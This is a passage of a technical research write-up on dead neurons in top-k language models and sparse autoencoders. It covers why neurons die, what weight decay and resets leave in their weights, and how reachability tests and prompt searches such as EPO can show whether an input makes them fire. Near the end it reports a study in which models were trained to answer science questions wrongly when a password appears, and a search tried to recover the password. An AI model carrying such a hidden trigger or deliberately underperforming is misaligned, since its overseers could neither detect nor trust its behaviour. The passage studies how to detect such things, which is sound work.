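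The choice of centre matters when a few tokens have extremely large activations. In one ModernBERT layer, subtracting the ordinary mean raised the share of dead neurons from 55 to 89 per cent, because such tokens had pulled the mean away from the typical activation. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the activations, is much less sensitive to these tokens. Subtracting the median instead brought the share of dead neurons to zero.

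A top-k rule can silence most latents even after the data are centred so that the average input is zero. This happened with Evo1, a model trained on DNA. In the layer studied, 4 of 4,096 directions accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in activations. Latents whose weights align with those four directions have the largest signals and take nearly all the top-k places. Centring removed all death by ReLU but initially left 73 per cent of latents outranked on every input, and about 58 per cent were still dead after training. Rescaling the data so that every direction varied equally reduced the initial figure to zero.

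### From SAE latents to a model's own neurons

The keys of a top-k feed-forward layer start as random numbers, as an SAE's encoder weights do. A large average input should therefore silence many of the layer's neurons at the start of training, and the top-k rule should silence far more of them than ReLU alone would.

In Wild and Anderson's first training batch, 3.0 per cent of neurons in the first layer and 12.5 per cent in the sixth stayed silent. These shares allow a rough estimate of γ in an untrained language model. With N = 8,192, C is 3.67, and the ReLU formula matches the shares when γ is about 2.0 in the first layer and 3.2 in the sixth. The true values may be somewhat lower, because the formula treats neighbouring tokens as independent.

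The Sparse Transformer's main model keeps 8 of 8,192 neurons, so t_k is 3.10. At γ = 3, the top-k formula gives about 95 per cent of neurons dead before training, whereas Korznikov and colleagues found 3.5 per cent dead after training. If the layers started near γ = 3, which is assumed rather than measured, training and the periodic resets revived nearly all of the dead neurons.

The initial death rate also can't explain why the Sparse Transformer with 16 winners among 16,384 neurons ended up with a much larger share of dead neurons than the one with 8 among 8,192. The formula depends on k and n only through their ratio, so it gives the same rate for both if γ is the same. Either γ differs between the two or something during training affects wide layers more.

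Dead neurons should also recover differently in the Sparse Transformer. Its formula for the layer doesn't subtract a bias from the input, so the slow route out of negative pre-activations is missing. But the earlier layers of a language model keep changing during training and can alter the average input themselves, whereas an SAE trains on fixed activations. The Sparse Transformer also uses RMSNorm, which rescales the running state to a standard length. This prevents the average input from being as long as AlphaFold3's, but doesn't remove its direction. RMSNorm usually also includes a learned multiplier for each dimension, which training could use to shrink a dimension with a large constant value.

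A top-k rule need not silence much of a layer, even without bias terms. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained transcoders without any biases on the language model Qwen3-8B-Base. With top-k rules and an AuxK-type loss, only 3.0 to 3.2 per cent of latents were silent over the last 8.2 million training tokens. A version that instead used JumpReLU, which gives each latent a learned threshold and doesn't fix the number of active latents, left 41.2 per cent dead despite having its own auxiliary loss. Zhuo and colleagues also discarded tokens with extremely large activations, which may have helped all the versions.

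### Neurons that die during training

Wild and Anderson tracked which neurons fired in the first batch and which still fired at the end of training. In their model, the initial shares explain little of what followed. The model has no top-k rule, so ReLU caused all the neuron deaths.

| Layer | Firing in the first batch (%) | Switched on later (%) | Switched off later (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.0 | 0.05 | 83.8 |
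| 2 | 93.2 | 1.7 | 15.6 |
| 3 | 90.9 | 2.6 | 22.5 |
| 4 | 89.0 | 4.3 | 20.2 |
| 5 | 88.2 | 8.5 | 10.6 |
| 6 | 87.5 | 12.2 | 3.8 |

The last two columns show how much the layers beneath a neuron affect whether it becomes active. Changes in the embedding and attention parts can shift a neuron's inputs even when its own weights don't change. Wild and Anderson suggest that one reason more neurons became active in the upper layers is that more of the network was changing beneath them. The first feed-forward layer has only the embedding and one attention step below it, and almost none of its silent neurons became active.

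Very few neurons stopped firing in the first 8,000 steps. The number of silent neurons then rose sharply and had more or less levelled off across the layers by step 50,000 of a million. Wild and Anderson take this as evidence against the usual explanation, that an occasional unusual batch produces a large gradient and pushes a neuron below zero. If that were the cause, neurons should go silent most often when the learning rate is highest, which Wild and Anderson place within the first 8,000 steps.

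The delay before the wave of deaths is weaker evidence against a high learning rate as the cause than it looks. The learning rate peaked at step 5,000 and then followed a cosine curve downwards. If that curve spans the rest of the run, the rate at step 50,000 was still more than 99 per cent of its peak, so the wave of deaths also took place at nearly the highest rate. Lowering the peak rate from 0.003 to 0.001 also left many more first-layer neurons alive. The delay still counts against purely random accidents, which should have begun as soon as the rate was high. It fits Wild and Anderson's view that neurons drop out as the model settles on the features it will use, but the timing alone doesn't establish this.

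The choice of optimiser can also leave neurons dead. In *Aurora*, Dewulf, Pai and colleagues (2026) studied Muon, an optimiser that several developers of large language models now use. Muon takes the running average of a weight matrix's gradients and rescales it so that all its singular values equal 1. This evens out the update across directions, but when the matrix has more neurons than input dimensions, some neurons can still get smaller updates than others. A neuron whose average gradient has length ε gets an update no longer than ε/s, where s is the smallest singular value of the matrix of average gradients. A neuron with a weak gradient therefore changes little, so it keeps contributing little and keeps getting a weak gradient.

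Dewulf and colleagues tested this explanation by forcing all neurons in a layer to receive equal-sized updates, which eliminated the dead neurons in their models. With plain Muon, the worst-affected neurons died early and never recovered. The Sparse Transformer used AdamW, so this mechanism can't explain its dead neurons. But its layers have up to 64 times as many neurons as input dimensions, and a similar model trained with Muon might lose neurons this way as well as through competition.

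A neuron can also fall out of use because its value shrinks. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) found this in a 30-million-parameter language model that, like the Sparse Transformer, was trained on TinyStories but uses a smooth activation function. Its neurons lose their values first, mostly in the first two of six layers, where about half end up nearly unused. The gradient equations show why the key then tends to follow. The key's gradient contains the product g · valueᵢ, so as the value shrinks towards zero, the key stops learning even on tokens where the neuron fires.

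Latents in SAEs can also die in this second, later way. Simon and colleagues started one SAE with mean-centring and no dead latents, but about 80 per cent of its latents died after they applied a heavy L1 penalty. Very high learning rates also killed latents that had started alive. Simon and colleagues suggest that lowering k during training could have a similar effect under a top-k rule. Centring therefore protects units at the start of training but does not prevent all later deaths.

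### Inputs with a different average

A neuron that is silent because of the average input may become active on data with a different average. If the average in a new domain differs from μ by a vector δ, each neuron's shift changes by key · δ on every token.

In the four-neuron layer, for example, adding (−4, −3) to each test input gives (−2, −2), (−3, −1) and (−1, −1). The differences between the inputs stay the same, so every signal is unchanged. But C's shift rises by 11, from −5.67 to 5.33, and its pre-activations become 6, 7 and 3. The other three neurons' pre-activations are now negative on every input, so C, which was dead on the original data, is the only neuron that fires.

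The γ formula gives a rough idea of how large the effect could be in a layer with random weights. With γ = 10, k = 64 and 8,192 units, about 189 units ever reach the top 64. Suppose a second domain has the same γ but an average at right angles to the first. About 189 units fire there too, but on average only about four of them also fire on the first domain, so about 185 were dead on the first. Even if the angle between the averages is only 26 degrees (a cosine of 0.9), roughly 40 per cent of the units that fire on the second domain were dead on the first. Mean-centring does not prevent this, because the centre comes from the original data and is wrong for the new domain.

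These figures are calculated for untrained weights, and the effect could be much smaller in a trained top-k model, especially if different kinds of text have similar averages. The Sparse Transformer's main model is far from the extreme case in which the same eight neurons win on every token, because 96.5 per cent of its neurons fire often enough to count as live. The average might still silence the remaining 3.5 per cent. If so, some of them should fire on a large share of the tokens in a new domain, not only on tokens with a particular meaning. This firing would be incidental unless the weights also encoded something about the new domain.

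The closest available evidence suggests that a change of domain does not easily revive dead neurons. Dewulf and colleagues looked for dead neurons in Rnj-1, an 8.3-billion-parameter language model trained with Muon, using two datasets of web text, one of code and one of mathematics. They found about 5,630 on each dataset, roughly 1 per cent of the total, and about 99.8 per cent of these were dead on all four. In the first layer of another model, Laguna-XS.2, about 28.6 per cent of neurons were dead, and these were also almost exactly the same ones on every dataset.

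That result doesn't settle the question for top-k models. Neurons in Rnj-1 don't compete for a fixed number of places, and because its activation function is smooth, its "dead" neurons have very weak activations and gradients rather than outputs of exactly zero. They also probably died because of Muon's unequal updates, not because of the average input. Web text, code and mathematics are all common in language models' training data, so the comparison covers changes of subject but perhaps no input that was unfamiliar to the model.

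## Does a dead neuron keep anything it learned?

A dead neuron can carry hidden behaviour only if training shaped its weights and nothing later erased them. A neuron that never fired during training received no gradient to learn from. One that fired for a while and then stopped may still hold what it learned, depending on how the optimiser and any resets changed its weights afterwards.

### Neurons that never fired and neurons that stopped

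In Wild and Anderson's ReLU model, 83.8 per cent of first-layer neurons switched off during training. Across all layers, about 86 per cent of the neurons silent at the end had fired in the first batch. Wild and Anderson estimate that only about 5 per cent of a layer's neurons started silent and never switched on. Their layer-by-layer figures imply that this share ranged from 0.3 per cent in the last layer, where 12.2 per cent of neurons switched on later, to 6.7 per cent in the fourth.

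Firing in the first batch doesn't show that a neuron has learned anything, because all the weights are still random. But few neurons in this model stopped firing before step 8,000, so most of those that died had received gradients for at least that long. Each step used at least 8,192 tokens, for a total of at least 65 million, which is plenty for a neuron to learn something from. Wild and Anderson did not examine the weights of the neurons that stopped firing, so what those neurons learned is unknown.

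Two other studies suggest what it might be. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) followed the neurons that language models use to make a verb agree with its subject. At each checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training), the study ranked neurons by how strongly they supported agreement and counted how many of the top-ranked ones were needed for half of the effect. The number fell early in training and levelled off about halfway through, although the models' accuracy on agreement stayed constant. Largely the same neurons ranked as important throughout. A neuron that drops out of such a group may have learned to do something that the remaining neurons still do. It isn't necessarily dead, though, because it can still fire for other purposes.

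The second study concerns grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later learns the general rule. In *Tracing the Path to Grokking* (2025), the number of inactive neurons fell rapidly while the network memorised and rose again afterwards. The rise began sooner with stronger weight decay. Some of the neurons that became inactive may therefore have held memorised examples, which would count as hidden behaviour if their weights survived. But the study measured only the total number of inactive neurons, so it doesn't show that the neurons used for memorising were the ones that later became inactive.

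Neurons that die under the Muon optimiser probably learned much less, because their updates stay close to zero for most of training. A small update at a single moment is weaker evidence that a neuron learned little. In the later layers of Rnj-1, Dewulf and colleagues found neurons with very small updates but large activations, which may have finished learning a stable feature. They warn that such neurons are hard to tell from dead ones from the finished model alone.

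### What weight decay leaves behind

Under AdamW, only weight decay still changes a silent neuron. With learning rate η and decay λ, each step multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ. After T silent steps,

w_T = w₀ × (1 − η₁λ)(1 − η₂λ) … (1 − η_Tλ)

A dead neuron's weights all shrink by the same factor, so its key and value become shorter but keep their directions. *Spec2Weights* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) proved a closely related result for the weights attached to an input that is zero on every training example. Those weights end as a scaled copy of their starting values, and the scale depends only on the optimiser's settings. The proof assumes that the optimiser starts with no record of past gradients. AdamW, however, still holds a running average of past gradients when a neuron stops firing, so the neuron's weights drift briefly, and after that they only shrink.

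When ηλ is small, the factor is close to e^(−λ × sum of the learning rates). In the Sparse Transformer, the learning rate falls along a cosine curve from 0.0003 to 0.00001 over 300,000 steps. Its average is 0.000155, so the learning rates sum to 46.5. With a decay of 0.1, a neuron that stayed silent for the whole run without a reset would keep e^(−4.65), or about 1 per cent, of its weight size. With a decay of 0.01, it would keep e^(−0.465), or about 63 per cent.

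A neuron that falls silent later keeps more, because less of the run remains and the learning rate is lower.

| Silent from step | Weight size left at decay 0.1 | Weight size left at decay 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 63% |
| 75,000 | 8% | 78% |
| 150,000 | 39% | 91% |
| 225,000 | 83% | 98% |

Korznikov and colleagues do not report the decay they used. The default in PyTorch, a widely used training library, is 0.01, while developers of large language models often choose 0.1.

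If the neuron ever fires again, its contribution will be scaled by the square of the factor above, because its pre-activation and the value it multiplies have both shrunk by that factor. At 63 per cent of the original weight size, the neuron would add about 39 per cent of what it once added on the same input, and at 1 per cent, about one ten-thousandth. Whether the neuron can still reach the top k with a shorter key depends on the other neurons' keys.

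Longer training at a higher learning rate can shrink the weights much further. Most of the neurons that died in Wild and Anderson's model were silent by step 50,000 of a million, and the learning rate peaked at 0.003. If the rate then followed a cosine curve down to zero, the learning rates over the remaining steps would sum to about 1,360. With a weight decay of 0.01, a neuron silent from step 50,000 would keep about a millionth of its weight size. With 0.0001, it would keep 87 per cent. Wild and Anderson do not report their weight decay either, so the thousands of dead neurons in their first layer could have kept nearly all of their learned weights or almost none.

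Older versions of Adam apply weight decay differently, by adding λw to the gradient. For a silent neuron, λw is the whole gradient. Adam divides each entry of the gradient by that entry's recent size, so every weight moves towards zero by about η per step, regardless of its size. The small weights reach zero first, so the neuron's direction changes as well as its length. Bhattacharjee and colleagues exclude this optimiser from their theorem for that reason.

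The TinyStories language model in *Grokking Can Be Steered* used this form of decay with a peak learning rate of 0.002. At that rate, a weight of 0.02 on a strictly silent neuron would reach zero about ten steps after the record of earlier gradients had faded, so a dead neuron in such a model would keep almost nothing it had learned.

The same study gives reason to expect that decay also wears away neurons that fire only rarely. Its model ended with many nearly unused neurons in the lower layers. When the study matched each neuron's decay to the size of its gradient, so that neurons with weak gradients decayed less, only 1.3 per cent of all neurons ended nearly unused. AdamW with a decay of 0.1 left 0.9 per cent. Whether a neuron stayed in use in this model therefore depended on the balance between its gradient and its decay. A neuron that responds to a rare pattern gets little gradient on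 average, so decay outweighs it unless decay is weak or the optimiser compensates.

### How resets replace the weights

In the Sparse Transformer, the periodic resets remove a silent neuron's weights entirely. Decay matters far less, shrinking the weights by at most 3 per cent in the 1,000 steps (about 16.4 million tokens) between resets, even at a decay of 0.1.

**The neurons that are dead at the end of training are probably recent random resets with little learned content.** This inference comes from the published training procedure, and nobody has checked it against the weights. The threshold for a dead neuron is one firing per million tokens, a fifth of the threshold for a reset. If a dead neuron fired as rarely on the training data at the last reset, that reset replaced its weights, and it has had at most 1,000 steps to learn since. If it fired often enough then to avoid being reset,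 its firing rate must have dropped by a factor of five or more within those steps. The learning rate during that period was about 0.00001, and AdamW normally moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate per step, so no weight could have moved by much more than 0.01, and most would have moved far less.

Chance is also unlikely to explain many of the dead neurons. A neuron that fires five times per million tokens, just enough to avoid a reset, would fire 12.5 times on average in validation data of about 2.5 million tokens. If its firings were independent, the probability that it would fire at most twice, and so count as dead, is about one in 3,000.

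Dead neurons are hard to revive with new weights late in training. The last tenth of the run accounts for less than 1 per cent of the summed learning rate, so a neuron reset in that period can hardly move from its random starting point. The final share of dead neurons gives a rough estimate of how often resets work over the whole run. Suppose every neuron starts out dead, each of 300 resets has the same chance q of reviving it, and revived neurons never die again. The share still dead at the end is then (1 − q)³⁰⁰. The 22.9 per cent in the widest model with k = 8 implies a q of about 0.5 per cent, and the main model's 3.5 per cent implies about 1.1 per cent. If live neurons also die during training, as they did in Wild and Anderson's model, the true chance of revival must be higher.

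This argument might not apply to a neuron that responds to a passage repeated many times in the training stories but absent from the validation stories. Resets presumably depend on firing during training, while the count of dead neurons uses validation stories, so this neuron could survive every reset and still count as dead. To do so, it would need to fire at least 82 times in each interval of 16.4 million tokens. Such a neuron would hold memorised text, which makes it the most likely form of hidden behaviour in this model.

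The second inference is that resets erase neurons that have learned rare patterns. Each training passage has 256 tokens, so a word that occurs once in every 1,000 passages makes up 3.9 tokens per million. A neuron that fires only on that word falls below the reset threshold and loses its weights at the next reset, although the word occurs about 19,000 times over the whole run. The neuron can keep what it learned only if it also fires on something more common.

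The resets make the Sparse Transformer a poor place to look for hidden behaviour in dead neurons. If a search found nothing, the reason could be that top-k models don't store rare patterns in rarely used neurons, or that the resets removed such neurons as soon as they formed. A model trained without resets would avoid this problem but probably have more dead neurons.

Both inferences depend on details that the released code could settle. Resets may stop before the end of training, in which case the dead neurons are older than 1,000 steps. The firing rate may come from a short sample of recent text, so some neurons are reset or spared by chance. A reset may also replace only the key and leave a learned value in place.

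The way a dead unit is reset also affects whether its weights look learned. Korznikov and colleagues describe their resets as random but cite standard practice for SAEs, where resets are not always random. For a top-k sparse code, *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) assigns each dead unit a randomly chosen data point. It sets the unit's output weights to the direction of the network's reconstruction error on that point, and its input weights to a tenth of the same vector. Even before any training, these weights would look learned in a comparison with random numbers, although they reflect only the error on one input.

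### Following dead neurons through the checkpoints

Researchers can test the first inference without training anything by using the checkpoints that Korznikov and colleagues released. They would find the neurons that are dead in the final model and look up the same neurons in the earlier checkpoints. A top-k model is well suited to this. In *TopK Language Models*, Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025) build the top-k rule into the language model partly because SAE features are difficult to compare across checkpoints. A separately trained SAE may learn different features each time. A neuron in the Sparse Transformer keeps its position in the layer throughout training, so no matching is needed.

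The first measurement is each neuron's firing rate at each checkpoint, on both training and validation stories. A neuron that fires on training stories but is silent on validation stories may store memorised text. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) defines the recovery rate as the share of units silent in one window of training that fire in the next. Its windows cover 10,000 steps and between 10 and 50 million tokens, because the study found that rare features often look dead in single batches. For the Sparse Transformer, the recovery rate would show whether the same neurons stay dead from one checkpoint to the next or the set of dead neurons keeps changing.

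Researchers can check whether a neuron recovered with its old weights or with new ones, which firing rates can't show, by computing the cosine similarity between its key at one checkpoint and its key at the next. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. If the neuron was silent throughout and never reset, decay only shortened its key, so the similarity is 1. If a random reset replaced the key, the similarity is close to 0. For two random vectors of 256 numbers, it varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√256, or about 0.06. A neuron that kept firing and learning should usually fall in between.

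This provides a clear test of the first inference. If the dead neurons are recent resets, their keys in the final model should be unrelated to their keys 30,000 steps earlier. A dead neuron whose key still closely resembles its key from an earlier step when it was active would be a counterexample. Researchers could then read the passages that activated it at that step to find out what it had learned.

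We can also compare the final weights with fresh random weights drawn by the same method the code uses. Dead neurons that were recently reset should match the fresh weights in length and in the spread of their entries. If some dead neurons clearly differ, training probably shaped them. A match would be weaker evidence of a recent reset, since a learned vector can have the same length and spread as a random one.

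A more direct check is to project a neuron's value onto the vocabulary by computing the cosine similarity between the value and every token's output vector. The highest scores indicate which tokens the neuron promotes. Korznikov and colleagues did this for 20 neurons, and the method works well for some of them. For the "made sure" neuron in the last layer, the top token is "to", with a similarity of 0.44, followed by "for" at 0.20. "To" usually follows "made sure" in the stories.

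Projecting the key onto the input embeddings works less well. The closest tokens to the same neuron's key include "uninterrupted", "Bomber" and "Scalia", with similarities of about 0.27, and none has an obvious connection with the phrase. Scores this high can arise by chance. If the vocabulary has between 10,000 and 50,000 tokens, the best match for a random vector of 256 numbers would have a similarity of about 0.25. By the last layer, the running state also differs greatly from the input embeddings. In the first layer, where the two are still close, the top match for the key of a neuron that responds to positive adjectives is "Good", at 0.33.

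Even a learned value can have a low top score, such as the first-layer neuron's 0.17, so a dead neuron with a low score could still have learned something. A dead neuron's value could also be random even if its top words are plausible story words. To test for learning, researchers would need to project several thousand random vectors onto the same vocabulary and check whether the dead neurons' scores exceed the range of the random scores more often than chance allows.

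The released checkpoints are much less useful for testing the second inference. They are 30,000 steps apart, with 30 resets in each gap, so a neuron could learn a rare pattern and lose it between two checkpoints. Researchers would have to retrain the model and save each neuron's weights just before every reset. They could then apply the vocabulary projection to the saved weights and run the saved neurons on training text to see whether they responded to rare words or phrases.

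## Can any input make a dead neuron fire?

A dead neuron is unreachable if no input vector to its layer can put it in the top k, or if no text makes the earlier layers produce such a vector. We can search for the vector using only that layer's weights. Searching for the text is much harder because it requires the whole network up to that layer.

### What the ranking allows

Without a bias, as in the Sparse Transformer, any key that isn't all zeros gives a positive pre-activation on exactly half of all input directions. Because ReLU passes positive values, only the competition for the top k places can make such a neuron unreachable. The length of the input x makes no difference, because doubling x doubles every pre-activation and leaves the ranking unchanged.

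Neuron i fires on an input in direction u if keyᵢ · u is positive and fewer than k other keys score higher. The higher-scoring keys are those beyond the flat surface that passes through the tip of keyᵢ at right angles to u. The lowest count of such keys over all directions is called the halfspace depth, or Tukey depth, of keyᵢ. Depth is 0 for a point on the outside of the cloud of keys and large for one near the middle. To account for the requirement that the score be positive, we add k copies of the origin to the cloud, so that at least k points score at least as high as the key in any direction where it scores zero or less. Ties aside, the neuron is then reachable if its key's depth is less than k.

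In the four-neuron layer, D has a depth of 1, so it can fire at k = 2 but not at k = 1.

At k = 1, there is an exact test for whether any input can make a neuron fire. The same problem arises in recommender systems that score each item by a dot product and show the user the best one. *Recommendations and User Agency* (2019), by Dean, Rich and Recht, showed that such a system can recommend exactly those items whose vectors are corners of the convex hull, the smallest convex shape containing all the vectors. *Quantifying Availability and Discovery in Recommender Systems via Stochastic Reachability* (2021) turned this into a linear program, which searches for an input that satisfies one linear inequality for each rival item. It also proved that, under certain conditions, adding one dimension is enough to make every item reachable without losing accuracy.

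Grivas and colleagues found the linear program slow with more than about 1,000 candidates, so they ran it only on words that had failed a quicker test. None of the 7 language models they tested had words that could never rank first, but 13 of the 143 translation models did. Most of those words were rare or garbled. The final layers of these models have 256 to 1,024 dimensions, so the result is a fair guide to the Sparse Transformer, which has 256. It suggests that trained vectors seldom become unreachable even when only the top one is selected, and a larger k makes this even less likely. Dead neurons may be more likely than average to be unreachable, though, because they have had little training, like those rare words.

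For larger k, the linear program would have to specify which rivals may stay ahead of the neuron. With k = 8 and 16,384 neurons, there are about 6 × 10²⁵ ways to choose these seven rivals. *The Stereotyping Problem in Collaboratively Filtered Recommender Systems* (2021) gives a condition for whether a chosen set of K items can fill the top K places, but testing one neuron this way would require repeating the check for every set that contains it. Cleverer methods avoid trying every set, but finding the depth exactly is NP-hard when the number of dimensions can vary, so no known method stays fast as the dimensions increase.

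### Feeding a neuron its own key

A test that takes much less compute is to set x equal to the dead neuron's own key and check whether the neuron ranks in the top k. Its pre-activation is then the square of its key's length. Any other neuron's pre-activation is the product of the two keys' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. Because a cosine is never above 1, a neuron whose key is no longer than the dead neuron's can't have a higher pre-activation. The dead neuron can therefore fail the test only if at least k other neurons have longer keys.

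In a layer of 16,384 random keys, all of length 1, in 256 dimensions, the cosines between keys have a standard deviation of 0.0625. The largest of one key's 16,383 cosines with the others is typically about four standard deviations above zero, or 0.25. When the input is a neuron's own key, that neuron therefore scores 1 and the next highest scores about 0.25. Every neuron in this layer can easily be made to fire this way, even at k = 1.

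If one key shrinks to length s, an input of length 1 in the same direction gives its neuron a score of s, and the other neurons' scores don't change. With k = 8, the neuron is selected only if s exceeds the eighth-highest of those scores, which is about 0.21, or 3.3 standard deviations above zero. It therefore stops being selected once its key is about a fifth as long as the others. With k = 64, the limit is about a sixth. Weight decay can shrink a key that far if the neuron stays silent long enough without being reset.

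An input can make a neuron fire without closely matching its key. If all 16,384 keys are random and equally long, each neuron fires on about one in 2,048 input directions. Yet for the same layer on 100,000 inputs with γ = 3, the top-k formula of Simon and colleagues gives a death rate of about 97 per cent. Nearly all of these neurons are dead because the inputs cover so few directions, not because the ranking excludes them.

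A neuron that fails the test may still be reachable. D fails at k = 2 because its own key, (1, 1), gives A and B scores of 4 and D only 2, but D does fire on (3, 0). When a rival keeps the target neuron from firing, Grivas and colleagues reflect the input x across the surface where the two tie, then try again. Reflecting (1, 1) across the surface between D and A gives (−0.2, 1.4), where the scores are −0.8 for A, 5.6 for B, −1 for C and 1.2 for D. D now ranks second, so one reflection shows that D is reachable at k = 2.

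Such tests can prove that a neuron is reachable but not that it is unreachable, so the number of neurons that pass is a lower bound on the number that are reachable. *Collaborative Filtering under Model Uncertainty* (2020) describes the same limitation for recommender systems that show several items at once, where a sampling test underestimates how many items are available.

### Showing that no vector works

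To prove a neuron unreachable, ties aside, it is enough to show that at least k rivals match or beat it whenever its pre-activation is positive. Suppose the neuron's key is a weighted sum of the keys in a group of rivals, with nonnegative weights that total at most 1. Whenever the neuron's pre-activation is positive, it can't exceed the highest pre-activation in the group, so at least one member matches or beats it. If k groups with no members in common have this property, the neuron can never win a place outright.

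A linear program can search for groups one at a time, removing each group's members before the next search. For D, A and B form one group, since D is a quarter of A plus a quarter of B, so D can't fire at k = 1. No second group exists, which is consistent with D being able to fire at k = 2. In general, though, failing to find k groups doesn't prove that the neuron is reachable.

A bias allows a simpler proof. As Grivas and colleagues point out, the length of the input matters once the scores include a bias, and normalisation fixes that length. With RMSNorm, the length is √d before the learned multipliers, where d is the number of dimensions. If w is the key after absorbing the multipliers, and b is the bias, then on every input

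pre-activation ≤ √d × ‖w‖ + b

If the right-hand side is zero or less, the ReLU outputs zero on every text. For example, with d = 256 and ‖w‖ = 0.5, the first term is 8, so a neuron with a bias of −9 can never fire. With a bias of −6 it can, but only on inputs whose cosine with w exceeds 0.75, which is 12 standard deviations above the mean for random directions.

On a few million random inputs, the largest value of w · x is about five times ‖w‖, while the bound allows up to 16 times. A neuron with a bias between −5 and −16 times ‖w‖ would probably look dead in a test of that size, although a well-aligned vector could still make it fire. The Sparse Transformer has no biases, so the bound can't rule out firing for any of its neurons. OPT has biases, so researchers could apply the bound to its dead neurons using only the released weights. OPT's normalisation step also adds a learned vector,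 so b must include that vector's product with the key.

### Trying other texts

The simplest way to look for an input that makes a dead neuron fire is to run the model on text unlike its test data. For the Sparse Transformer, this could be legal contracts, computer code, other languages or random strings of tokens. No published study appears to have done this for the dead neurons of a top-k language model.

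Such a run should record whether each neuron fires and the best rank it reaches. With k = 8, a neuron that once ranked ninth is much closer to firing than one that never rose above 5,000th, and the text that got it to ninth is a good starting point for a search.

In the first layer, researchers can try every token. When a text consists of a single token, attention has no other tokens to draw on, so the input to the first feed-forward layer depends only on that token. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 50,000 possible inputs, which a computer can check in seconds. Checking all 2.5 billion pairs is also feasible for a model this small, but checking all triples would take 50,000 times as long as checking the pairs. It is sensible to start with single tokens because many first-layer neurons respond to individual words. When Korznikov and colleagues traced how their model completes a sentence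 about a hungry boy, they found first-layer neurons that fire on "for", "something" and "to".

This test would probably make some dead neurons fire. The vocabulary includes tokens such as "Scalia" that children's stories hardly ever use. The Sparse Transformer has separate vectors for reading a token and for predicting it, so a token that never appears in the stories gets no gradient on its input vector. That vector keeps its random starting direction, and even if weight decay shrinks it, RMSNorm restores its length. Such tokens therefore feed almost random directions into the first layer. In the main model, where 8 of 8,192 neurons fire, a neuron with a key of typical length would fire on about one in 1,024 of these tokens, or about ten if the vocabulary contains 10,000 of them. A dead neuron with a shorter key would fire less often. This prediction is based on the design and can be tested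 with the released model alone, but it doesn't cover whether such firings would matter to the model's output.

Above the first layer, testing single tokens covers much less of a neuron's possible inputs, because the neuron can depend on combinations of words that earlier layers have processed.

### Searching for a prompt

Researchers can construct a text for a particular neuron instead of trying texts that already exist. They have long done this with image models by adjusting pixels to make a neuron fire more strongly. Text is harder to adjust because a token can't change by a small amount.

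Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, adapted a method that other researchers had developed to make language models produce forbidden answers. Their algorithm, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), starts from eight random prompts of 12 tokens. It uses gradients to estimate which 512 tokens would be the most useful replacements at each position, then makes 32 variants of each prompt by swapping one token at a time. It scores every variant by

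neuron's activation − λ × average surprise

where surprise measures how unlikely the model finds each token. The eight places in the population have different values of λ, so some favour natural text and others favour a strong activation at any cost. The algorithm keeps the best variant for each λ and repeats the process 300 times. One run took about 200 seconds on a single GPU for a model with 12 billion parameters.

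EPO can find inputs that ordinary text doesn't contain. One neuron in the tenth layer responds to phrases such as "for example". EPO's prompts showed that it also responds to the misspelling "exmaple", and more strongly when a prompt combines several such phrases. At a similar level of surprise, these prompts activated the neuron more strongly than the best examples from 500 million tokens of ordinary text.

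A dead neuron needs a different target, because an output stuck at zero gives the search no gradient to follow. A better target is the margin

keyᵢ · x − max(0, r)

where r is the k-th highest pre-activation among the other neurons. The neuron fires when the margin is positive. The margin also changes while the neuron is silent, so a search can tell whether an edit brings the neuron closer to firing.

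One experiment by Thompson and colleagues resembles the case of a dead neuron with a random key. They chose 50 random directions in each of seven layers and tried to push the running state as far as possible along each one. EPO pushed it further than the best passages in 100 million tokens of ordinary text did. When they allowed only prompts that were reasonably natural according to the model's predictions, the ordinary passages did slightly better. So strange text can reach parts of the vector space that a large corpus misses, but a search restricted to natural text may add little to running the model on more ordinary text. The experiment measured how far the state moved compared with its movement under random prompts, so it doesn't show how closely the state lined up with each direction.

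*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) applied EPO to 205 SAE latents and developed two variants. In one, a second language model periodically rewrites the prompts. In the other, a different kind of model fills in the words around the most useful tokens. Even the original EPO produced prompts that activated about 95 per cent of the latents more strongly than the strongest known examples from ordinary text. But Graham and colleagues left out latents that fire on fewer than 10 tokens per million, because their results would be hard to interpret. That cut-off is ten times the Sparse Transformer's threshold for a dead neuron.

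Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, examined why these searches get stuck. In tests on 486 latents in Gemma 2 2B, they found that the gradient is a noisy guide. Swaps that improved the prompt were spread almost evenly over the gradient's ranking of candidate tokens, although the largest gains were more common near the top. The starting prompt and chance also affect the result. Two runs from the same prompt typically ended with activations that differed by 20 per cent of the activation on the strongest dataset example. ADAPT therefore builds several starting prompts from words to which the model gives high probability, develops them separately, and mixes gradient-guided swaps with swaps proposed by the model. It reached a higher activation than EPO on 78.6 per cent of latents, in about 80 seconds per run. At that speed, one run for each of the roughly 1,430 dead neurons across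 five layers of the Sparse Transformer's main model would take 32 hours on one GPU, and probably much less because the model is far smaller than Gemma.

### What a failed search shows

A prompt that makes a neuron fire proves that it can, because anyone can run the model on the prompt and check. A failed search is much weaker evidence that it can't, since these search methods often miss inputs that exist. Thompson and colleagues ran EPO 60 times on the "for example" neuron, changing only the random starting prompts, and the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Example-related phrases are the neuron's main trigger only at activations above 5, so at least one run missed its main subject.

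Graham and colleagues provide a harder test, because they knew the right answer in advance. They trained models to give wrong answers to science questions whenever the prompt contained a password, then used EPO to look for the password. EPO found the one-word password "flower" in 5.1 per cent of cases and never found "blooming flower" or "lovely blooming flower". The search changes one token at a time, and getting only half of a password right may bring no improvement. Trying every token in the vocabulary would have found the one-word password, so exhaustive checks that take little compute should come before a gradient search.

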